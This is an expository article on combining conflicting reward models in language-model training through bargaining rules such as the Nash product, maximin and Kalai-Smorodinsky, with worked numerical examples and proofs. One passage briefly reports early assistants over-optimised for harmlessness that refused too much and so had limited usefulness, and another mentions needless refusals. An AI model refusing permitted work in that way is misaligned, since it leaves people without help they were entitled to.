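# Bargaining Solutions for Combining Conflicting Reward Models in Language Model Training

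## The problem of several reward models and one policy

A language model first learns to predict text, and later training pushes it towards responses that people rate highly. This later stage relies on reward models, which are learned functions that score a response to a prompt. A developer often has several to balance, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, or one for correct answers and one for short ones. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of balancing as the default setting for general-purpose language models. Some scores come instead from simple programs, such as a checker for mathematical answers, and combining them poses the same problem.

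Training needs one objective, so somebody has to decide how much of one score to give up for another. The usual method is a weighted sum, which adds the scores in fixed proportions. Bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how parties with opposed interests should share the benefits of an agreement, offers three other rules. All three measure each reward's gain over a fallback, the scores that count as "no agreement". Maximin maximizes the smallest gain. The Nash product rule maximizes the product of the gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives every reward the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

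### From comparisons to a trained policy

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade either one. The data for a reward model therefore usually consist of comparisons: a prompt x, the response an annotator preferred, and the response the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

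P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, define the loss for each comparison as minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

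The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change the predictions, so the zero point cannot be determined from comparisons. Zeng and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming a known score for one reference response. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) instead assumes that every reward model has the same known average score under some base policy. It is harder to determine how much improvement one point represents, and whether it represents the same amount on two reward models.

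A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training on a single reward model looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected score over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model π_ref, which is the model before reward training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

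The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, and the reward model scores the rarer one two points higher. The rarer response's probability then rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = ½. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

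Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice training works from samples. One widely used method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives response j the advantage

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

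Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If all four score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group. With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, so scores ten times as large would give the same advantages. With several rewards, the result depends on whether the trainer combines the scores before or after dividing.

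### Two scores that disagree

*Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates the conflict with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response B follows the instruction more fully than response A and is better structured, so the helpfulness label favours B. B is also the harmful one, so the harmlessness label favours A. Two reward models that fit these labels rank the pair in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for its own criterion.

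Suppose A scores 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, while B scores 3 and −2. With equal weights, A wins by 3 to 1. Doubling the weight on helpfulness produces a tie at 4, and tripling it puts B ahead by 7 to 5. The comparisons used to train the two reward models contain no information about which weighting is correct.

The conflict appeared early in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes policies that had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which greatly limited their usefulness. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In effect, they changed the weights on the two objectives implicitly, through the mix of data.

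*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and both. The mixed model, which would avoid the need to combine separate reward models, did not consistently perform nearly as well as the single-objective models. The study also suggests that the two objectives are not entirely opposed, because harmlessness training helped on adversarial tests that penalise superficially helpful but imprecise answers, which users seeking help would also want to avoid.

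### Several objectives or several groups

So far, all the scores have belonged to one designer with several goals. The same mathematics also applies when each reward model stands for a group of people and the groups want different things. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Half of a population scores three alternatives A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, each alternative in a pair is preferred half the time, so a single reward model has no basis for picking B as the compromise. With a separate reward model for each half, maximin and the Nash product both select B. An equally weighted sum still does not single out B, because all three alternatives total 1.

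A pooled reward model therefore already contains a rule for settling disagreements, even if nobody chose it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify that rule in an idealised setting with complete data and a free score for every response. Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks responses as the Borda count does, by how often a random annotator would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. (The same survey covers "Nash learning from human feedback", which concerns an equilibrium between two policies competing for annotators' preferences and is a different idea from Nash bargaining.)

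Xiong and Singh treat earlier work on groups as a special case of the problem with several objectives. They also combine the two, with groups that share the same reward models but give them different weights. The same algebra works for objectives and groups, but the reasons for choosing a rule carry over less well. A designer may decide that harmlessness counts ten times as much as brevity, but a group of people could fairly object to being given so little weight, because equal treatment is a moral demand for groups in a way that it is not for objectives. People can also misreport what they want in order to shift the result. Zhong and colleagues assume that they do not, and cite later work showing that procedures of this kind, including their own, are not guaranteed to prevent such manipulation.

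### The return vector and its surroundings

A policy's return vector lists its expected score from each reward model, averaged over prompts and responses, whether the scores belong to objectives or groups. With two reward models, the vector is a point in a plane. The following example uses invented numbers, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis.

| Point | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
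|---|---|---|
| Reference model (fallback point) | 1 | 1 |
| Policy trained on harmlessness alone | −3 | 5 |
| Compromise policy | 5 | 3 |
| Policy trained on helpfulness alone | 11 | −1 |
| Ideal point | 8 | 4 |

The feasible set contains every return vector that some available policy can reach. Here it is the four-sided region with the first four points at its corners. Mixing policies produces the points between the corners. For example, if a system flips a coin before each response to choose which of two policies will answer, its expected scores are halfway between those of the two policies. Real feasible sets have less regular shapes, and a developer sees only the points that finished training runs have reached.

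One return vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. The compromise policy dominates the reference model. Neither of the two single-reward policies dominates the other, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that in such cases nobody can name a best policy without further information about priorities. The feasible vectors that no other feasible vector dominates form the Pareto front. In the picture, it is the bent line along the upper right edge, from (−3, 5) through (5, 3) to (11, −1). Moving along the front raises one score and lowers the other. Each additional point of harmlessness lowers helpfulness by four points on the left of the bend and by one and a half points on the right.

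Bargaining theorists call the fallback point the disagreement point. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, remarks that a designer has to specify it but usually leaves it implicit. The reference model's scores are a natural choice, since they are the scores we would get if reward training changed nothing. Measuring gains from these scores also avoids the problem that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't set a zero point. Adding a constant to every score shifts the policy's score and the fallback equally, so the gain stays the same.

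The ideal point combines the best score each reward model could get if it alone mattered, provided no other score falls below its fallback. Helpfulness can reach 11 only if harmlessness falls to −1. If harmlessness has to stay at its fallback of 1 or above, the best helpfulness is 8. By the same reasoning, the best harmlessness is 4, not 5. The ideal point (8, 4) lies outside the feasible set, as it must whenever the rewards really conflict. The largest possible gains over the fallback are 7 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while the compromise policy gains 4 and 2.

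Xiong and Singh use a slightly different vector, subtracting from every coordinate the penalty for diverging from the reference model. This penalty is zero for the reference model itself, so its point stays where it was, while the points for other policies move down and to the left.

### Averages or single responses

A rule for combining scores can be applied either after or before averaging over responses. Policy-level aggregation averages each score over many responses and then applies the rule to the averages. Per-response aggregation applies the rule to each response's scores and then averages the results. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the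 average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With a non-linear rule, the two methods can lead to different policies.

The product of gains can rank policies differently depending on whether it is computed from a policy's average gains (at policy level) or computed for each response and then averaged (per response). For example, one response might gain 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and another 0 and 3. A policy that gives each half of the time has average gains of 1.5 and 1.5, so its product is 2.25 at policy level. Per response, its product is 0, because each response gains 0 on one of the two measures. A policy that always gives a third response, which gains 1 on both, has a product of 1 either way. It therefore ranks below the mixed policy at policy level and above it per response. These numbers come from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew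 and colleagues, 2014), which presents them as a choice between a gamble and a sure outcome.

Maximin's ranking also reverses, from 1.5 against 1 at policy level to 0 against 1 per response. The average of the minimum can never exceed the minimum of the averages, so per-response maximin is the stricter standard. In the example of the divided population, B wins outright only when the rule applies to single responses. A policy that chooses at random between A and C gives each half an expected score of ½, the same as B, so the two tie under any policy-level rule.

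The right order depends on who experiences the outcomes. Roijers and colleagues favour averaging first when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and scoring single outcomes when each run serves a different user. Chatbots are used in both ways. Someone who talks to an assistant every day may not mind if one answer is too long and the next too short. But a needless refusal to one person does not make a dangerous answer to another any less dangerous, which is a strong reason to score single responses, at least for harmlessness.

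The literature does not always distinguish between combining the scores of a single response and combining expected scores. Xiong and Singh introduce their problem with a formula that combines the scores of a single response, using a family of averages that ranges from the weighted sum to the minimum. They then optimise an objective that applies the same family to expected scores. The two methods are equivalent for the weighted sum but generally differ for every other member of the family.

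## The four rules and the theorems behind them

Each of the four rules selects one vector from a feasible set of return vectors as the training target. In the formulas below, u₁, …, uₙ are a policy's expected scores on n reward models, and d₁, …, dₙ are the fallback scores. The gain on reward i is gᵢ = uᵢ − dᵢ. The best possible gain, bᵢ, is the ideal point's score on reward i minus dᵢ.

| Rule | What it maximizes |
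|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with fixed positive weights |
| Maximin | the smallest of g₁, …, gₙ |
| Nash product | g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smallest of g₁/b₁, …, gₙ/bₙ |

The three bargaining rules consider only policies with no negative gain. Without this limit, the product could give a high score to a policy that loses on both rewards, because gains of −2 and −3 multiply to 6. The weighted sum has no such limit and does not use the fallback. In the earlier example, equal weights favour the policy trained on helpfulness alone over the compromise policy by 10 to 8, although the helpfulness policy is less harmless than the reference model.

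With two rewards, maximin follows a 45-degree line from the fallback point, so both gains rise equally, and stops at the edge of the feasible set. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does the same along the line from the fallback point to the ideal point, so both rewards reach the same fraction of their best possible gain.

The rules use only these numbers, so two training problems with the same feasible set and fallback get the same answer, even if the second reward measures harmlessness in one and brevity in the other. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that critics of bargaining theory have objected to it.

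### One front on two scales

Suppose reward 1 runs from 0 to 4, reward 2 runs from 0 to 1, and the fallback point is (0, 0). The Pareto front is the curve

u₂ = 1 − (u₁/4)²

A small increase in reward 1 lowers reward 2 by u₁/8 times as much. This ratio rises along the curve but never exceeds one half, so an equal-weight sum keeps increasing with reward 1 and is largest at (4, 0). Maximin makes the two rewards equal, so u₁ = 1 − (u₁/4)², which gives 0.94 for both. The Nash product, u₁ − u₁³/16, is largest at u₁ = 4/√3, or about 2.31, where reward 2 is 0.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each reward the same fraction t of its maximum, so t = 1 − t². The solution is about 0.618, which gives 2.47 on reward 1 and 0.62 on reward 2.

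Dividing every score of reward 1 by 4 changes neither the policies nor the order in which reward 1 ranks them. The front becomes u₂ = 1 − u₁², and the choices are as follows.

| Rule | Choice on the original scale | Choice after dividing reward 1 by 4 | The new choice in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (4, 0) | (0.5, 0.75) | (2, 0.75) |
| Maximin | (0.94, 0.94) | (0.62, 0.62) | (2.47, 0.62) |
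| Nash product | (2.31, 0.67) | (0.58, 0.67) | (2.31, 0.67) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (2.47, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.62) | (2.47, 0.62) |

Dividing reward 1 by 4 has the same effect on the sum as cutting its weight to a quarter, so reward 1 drops from 4 to 2 in original units. Under maximin, it rises from 0.94 to 2.47, because reward 1 now needs a larger improvement in original units to match each point of reward 2. The Nash product's choice does not change, because the division shrinks every policy's product by the same factor. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice does not change either, because the division shrinks the gain in reward 1 and its best possible gain by the same factor.

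After the division, both best possible gains equal 1, and maximin agrees with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In general, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is maximin with each reward measured in units of its own best possible gain.

Scale invariance covers multiplying payoffs and adding constants to them, but not curved transformations such as logarithms and square roots. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the only open question is a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union values a deal at 1 − t, the candidate country values it at t, and both value failure at 0. All three bargaining rules give t = ½. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results at ½ but moves the maximin result to ⅔. But if the candidate's payoff is √t, the Nash result falls to ⅓ and the Kalai-Smorodinsky result to 0.38. The candidate still prefers higher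 tariffs, but the curved payoff represents greater risk aversion, and both rules give a more risk-averse party a worse deal. A party that can choose what to report therefore does better by appearing less risk-averse than it is.

Kıbrıs cites a 1969 result by the economist Lloyd Shapley that, for two parties, only dictatorship and permanent disagreement give the same outcome under every order-preserving transformation of the scores. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) replaces scores with ranks and applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to those. Taking the logarithm of a score then no longer affects the choice, but the ranks depend on which candidates happen to be sampled, so the choice does too.

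### Nash's theorem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating and asked how much each should expect from the deal. Rather than propose a formula and defend it, Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet and proved that only one formula meets them. In later terminology, the conditions are:

- **Pareto optimality:** no feasible alternative makes one party better off without hurting the other.
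- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two parties leaves the problem unchanged, they receive equal gains.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one party's utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant, does not change which agreement the rule selects.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule did not choose leaves the choice unchanged.

Nash proved that the Nash product is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, provided the feasible set is convex. He derived scale invariance from utility theory instead of assuming it separately. Choices between gambles determine a person's utility function only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, so the outcome should not depend on which version the theorist uses. He justified independence by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of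 the other bargains.

The proof is short, and the curved front shows each step in numbers.

1. Rescale both rewards so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). In the example this means dividing reward 1 by 2.31 and reward 2 by 0.67. With x and y for the rescaled rewards, the front becomes y = 1.5 − x²/2.
2. Show that no feasible point has x + y greater than 2. If there were such a point, convexity would make the whole line segment from it to (1, 1) feasible. Points on the segment close to (1, 1) would then have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum.
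3. Draw a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal x = y, has one side on the line x + y = 2, and contains the whole feasible set.
4. Pretend for a moment that every point in the square is feasible. Symmetry requires x = y and Pareto optimality requires x + y = 2, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose (1, 1).
5. Delete everything in the square that was not feasible to begin with. The point (1, 1) survives, so independence requires the rule to keep choosing it.
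6. Undo the rescaling. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is (2.31, 0.67), the point with the largest product.

Any rule that satisfies the axioms therefore chooses the point that maximizes the Nash product, and it is easy to check that this rule does satisfy them. Independence lets steps 3 to 5 replace the real feasible set with a symmetric one, so the real set's shape away from the chosen point does not affect the answer.

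Nash's own example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing an equal-weight sum would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a higher total (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56). Maximizing the product gives Jack the ball because the transfer raises his gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by only a seventh.

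Dropping symmetry allows one reward to count for more than another. Kıbrıs describes weighted Nash rules, which maximize g₁^p₁ × g₂^p₂ for exponents that add up to 1. These rules keep the other three properties. On the curved front, exponents of ⅓ for reward 1 and ⅔ for reward 2 move the choice from (2.31, 0.67) to (1.79, 0.80). A designer who wants harmlessness to count for more can therefore give it a larger exponent without making the result depend on the units of the reward models.

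The theory of negotiation provides a separate argument for the product. When two players take turns proposing how to divide a good, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as both become more patient. This is partly why economists treat the product as a prediction as well as a recommendation. Reward models don't negotiate, so only the recommendation matters for training, and that depends on the axioms.

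### When the options grow

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives. A party that accepts a compromise when it could have had an excellent outcome can reasonably point to what it gave up, so outcomes that nobody chose may be relevant to what is fair. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, they kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the options improve for one party while the other's best possible score stays the same, the first party does not end up worse off. For two parties, these four axioms again give a unique solution.

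The Nash product violates this condition. If the fallback is (0, 0) and the feasible set is the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), the product is largest at (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the region then expands to the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). Every old option is still available, each party's best possible score is still 1, and the highest attainable level of reward 2 has risen for every level of reward 1 strictly between 0 and 1. Yet the product is now largest at (1, 0.7), so party 2's score falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

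The equal-weight sum makes the same move, because the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7. Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both select (0.77, 0.77), which benefits both parties. In training, a better base model could make more harmlessness available at each level of helpfulness, yet the Nash product could then select a less harmless policy than before.

The proof of the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem resembles Nash's, but it starts with a smaller region and expands it to the full feasible set. We first rescale so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). On the curved front, the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice is then (0.618, 0.618). We start with the region whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618). This region is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force the choice of (0.618, 0.618). We then add back the rest of the feasible set. The ideal point stays at (1,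 1), so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Because (0.618, 0.618) lies on the Pareto front, neither can gain without the other losing, so the choice does not change.

Without independence, a rule's choice can change when options it did not choose are removed. Suppose the options are all non-negative pairs with u₁ + u₂ at most 1, again with the fallback at (0, 0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses (½, ½). If we remove every option that gives party 1 more than ½, (½, ½) is still available, but party 1's best possible gain falls from 1 to ½. Party 2's is still 1, so giving both parties equal fractions of their best possible gains now requires party 2 to get twice as much as party 1, and the choice moves to (⅓, ⅔). The Nash product and maximin stay at (½, ½).

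The same example shows another weakness, a violation of strong monotonicity, which says that no party may lose when the feasible set expands in any way. If the options with u₁ above ½ become available again, the feasible set only grows, yet party 2 drops from ⅔ to ½. This does not violate individual monotonicity, because party 1's best possible score changed.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the theorem that characterizes maximin. As Kıbrıs presents it, maximin is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and translation invariance, which is the part of scale invariance that concerns shifts.

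Weak Pareto optimality rules out a choice only if some alternative is better for every party. It differs from full Pareto optimality when one reward reaches a ceiling. Suppose reward 1 can reach 2 and reward 2 can reach 1, with no conflict between them. The equal-gain point is (1, 1). No alternative improves both rewards, but (2, 1) raises reward 1 without lowering reward 2. A maximin rule that requires equal gains misses this improvement. The usual remedy is to break ties by maximising the next-smallest gain.

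Kalai's theorem has an equally short proof. It starts, on the original scale of the curved front, with the square whose corners are (0, 0), (0.94, 0), (0, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.94). Symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (0.94, 0.94). Expanding the square to the full feasible set must not reduce either gain, and (0.94, 0.94) is already on the Pareto front, so the choice stays there. The proof never rescales one reward separately, and doing so could change the rule's choice. Maximin therefore requires one point of gain on reward 1 to be equivalent to one point on reward 2.

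### Harsanyi's case for adding

The weighted sum has an axiomatic defence too, although it starts from a ranking of outcomes and not from a bargain. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on how people, and society as a whole, should rank uncertain prospects. In the standard form of the theorem, three conditions are enough:

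- Each party ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The overall ranking, whether it belongs to society or to an impartial observer, also follows expected utility.
- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the overall ranking.

The third condition makes the overall value of a policy depend only on its vector of scores. Expected utility then requires the value of a coin toss between two policies to be the average of their values. The coin toss's expected scores are also the average of the two policies' scores. A function that preserves averages for every pair of policies must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. To make every weight positive, the theorem also needs a Pareto condition, which requires a prospect that is better for one party and worse for none to rank higher overall.

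The extreme policies on the curved front are (4, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a Nash product of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected gains of 2 and 0.5, and so a product of 1. Maximin also ranks the coin toss above both policies, at 0.5 against 0. If these rules apply to expected scores, both conflict with Harsanyi's requirement that the overall ranking follow expected utility. Their defenders can accept this conflict, because many people would say that giving two groups an even chance is fairer than handing everything to one of them, and an overall ranking that follows expected utility can't reflect this view.

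The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying a utility by 4 and dividing its weight by 4 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the weights mean nothing until somebody has fixed the units. Harsanyi held that the weights have an objective basis if enough is known about the individuals, and otherwise rest on value judgements. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a plain-language account of the theorem, points out that its conditions allow some people to count for more than others. It also quotes Harsanyi's separate argument for weighting everyone equally, which is that an observer with the same chance of ending up in anyone's place would judge a society by the average of its members' utilities. This thought experiment works for groups of users but has no obvious counterpart for helpfulness and brevity, since they are not people whose place an observer could take.

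Researchers on language models have applied Harsanyi's theorem mainly to groups of people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite it to justify training for a population's average utility. They then show that fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons can miss this target badly. In a version of their example, 70% of users prefer option 1 to option 2 by one point, and 30% prefer option 2 by ten. Average utility is 2.3 points higher for option 2. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula a randomly drawn user picks option 1 about 51% of the time, so the pooled reward model ranks option 1 higher. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify using the pooled score, because that score is not a sum of utilities.

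Relative utilitarianism makes the sum independent of units by rescaling each utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Pivato defends this method in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. The paper shows, among other results, that over a random sequence of future bargaining problems, the method gives each person the highest expected utility of any solution that does not depend on scale. On the curved front, its solution is (2, 0.75) in the original units.

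Like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the normalized sum violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in the opposite direction. Both rules normalize by each reward's best possible gain. Removing every policy that scores above 3 on reward 1 reduces that reward's best possible gain from 4 to 3. As a result, reward 1 falls from 2.47 to 2.14 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under the normalized sum it rises from 2 to 2.67, because dividing by 3 instead of 4 makes each point of reward 1 count for more.

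### Power means

The equal-weight sum, the Nash product and maximin belong to a single family. For positive gains, the power mean with parameter p is

M_p = [(g₁^p + … + gₙ^p)/n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the equal-weight sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, (g₁ × … × gₙ)^(1/n), which ranks them in the same order as the Nash product. For any fixed set of gains, the mean never rises as p falls, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the smallest gain, that of the worst-off reward. Xiong and Singh combine reward models with a formula from the same family.

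On the original scale of the curved front, lowering p moves the choice steadily away from reward 1.

| p | Choice | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | equal-weight sum |
| ½ | (3.02, 0.43) | |
| 0 | (2.31, 0.67) | Nash product |
| −1 | (1.74, 0.81) | harmonic mean |
| −10 | (1.11, 0.92) | |
| −∞ | (0.94, 0.94) | maximin |

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a list of standard axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. Independence of scale here means that changing the units for all parties together doesn't change the ranking of policies. For example, multiplying every gain by 4 multiplies M_p by 4 for every p, so the ranking stays the same. Nash's scale invariance allows a different multiplier for each reward, and p = 0 gives the only power mean that satisfies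 it. For every other p, the result also depends on the units, so a developer whose reward models have unrelated units can't treat the choice of p as purely a question of fairness.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is not in the family because it first divides each gain by its best possible value, then takes the minimum, which is the p = −∞ case. Relative utilitarianism divides the gains in the same way but uses p = 1.

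Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different policy, so they train a small portfolio of policies instead of committing to one value of p. For every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible mean. In a healthcare example where the policy decides which patients to contact, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% for every p. The people in charge can then compare how the three policies affect different age and education groups, instead of having to agree on a value of p.

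### Three or more rewards

Nash's theorem extends to any number of parties, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem does not, as Roth proved with a simple example in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. Suppose the fallback is (0, 0, 0) and the only other policies are one with gains (0, 1, 1), one with gains (1, 0, 1), and mixtures of the three. Each reward can reach 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1), and the rule requires three equal gains. But in every mixture the third gain is the sum of the other two, so all three can be equal only if they are all zero. The rule therefore selects the fallback and forgoes all the gains available from training.

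The outcome is less extreme if a policy can always be made worse on one reward without affecting the others. The point (½, ½, ½) then becomes feasible, and the rule chooses it. But an even mixture of the two original policies gives (½, ½, 1), so the rule still gives up half of the third reward to keep all three equal.

Roth also proved that with three or more parties, no rule is Pareto optimal, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity covers only expansions that leave the ideal point unchanged. The proof compares Roth's example with a larger set that contains every vector of gains between 0 and 1 whose total is at most 2. The larger set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must give each party ⅔. In the smaller set, Pareto optimality requires the third party to get 1. Both sets have the ideal point (1, 1, 1), so monotonicity requires every party to get at least as much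 in the larger set as in the smaller one, but the third party's gain falls from 1 to ⅔.

The available repairs keep Pareto optimality and weaken monotonicity. The solution in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) measures each player's gain as a fraction of that player's best possible gain. It maximizes the smallest fraction, then the second smallest, and so on. In Roth's example this gives (½, ½, 1). Imai proved that this is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution that also satisfies limited forms of both disputed axioms. In these limited forms, deleting unchosen options must leave the choice unchanged if the ideal point stays the same, and individual monotonicity applies only between feasible sets that are comparable in a certain sense.

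A simpler repair, known as the efficient maxmin solution, is to consider only policies on the Pareto front and pick one whose smallest fraction is as large as possible. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) uses it for engineering and machine learning problems with many objectives. It also gives (½, ½, 1) in Roth's example, but it can leave ties. If the Pareto front contains policies with fractions of (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.8, 0.7), both have a smallest fraction of 0.5. Imai's method then compares their second-smallest fractions and chooses the second policy, because 0.7 is larger than 0.6.

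A developer with five or six reward models can repair the rule by maximizing the smallest fraction and breaking ties by the next smallest, which is hardly more complicated than the original rule. But the repaired rule no longer guarantees that enlarging the feasible set without changing the ideal point never lowers any reward. That guarantee is one of the main reasons for preferring the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to the Nash product.

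The table below compares the four rules for two rewards, a convex feasible set and equal weights in the sum. Most of its entries come from Kıbrıs. If the weights are unequal, the sum is no longer symmetric, but the rest of its column stays the same.

| Property | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Weak form only | Yes | Yes (weak form at best with three or more rewards, unless repaired) |
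| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No reward below its fallback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by shifting a reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No |

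## Whether the axioms fit reward models

Nash wrote his axioms for people whose utilities come from choices between gambles. A reward model's scores come from comparisons between texts, so an argument that supports an axiom for people may fail for reward models.

### What a point of reward means

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, and because annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, the zero point can differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), which is about learning how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses across prompts, mainly because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which helps annotators label them more accurately.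 These comparisons would also fix the prompts' zero points relative to one another. The bargaining rules don't need this as long as the policy and the fallback answer the same prompts, because the rules use only the policy's gains over the fallback.

The unit of the scores is a bigger problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model with random noise in the quality of each response. The derivation works only if the noise has a scale of exactly one, so a point of reward is a unit of annotator noise. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is more concise, and 73% of the time about which gives safer medical advice. Bradley-Terry fitting would put the first pair 2.9 points apart and the second 1 point apart. The gap for conciseness is larger because conciseness is easier to judge,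 even though nobody has said that it matters more.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary between responses. Comparisons alone then cannot determine the level of the scores or the joint scale of scores and noise. The paper adds two anchors, which are judgments about whether a response clears a fixed quality level. These determine both the level and the scale, but not how much safety one point of conciseness is worth.

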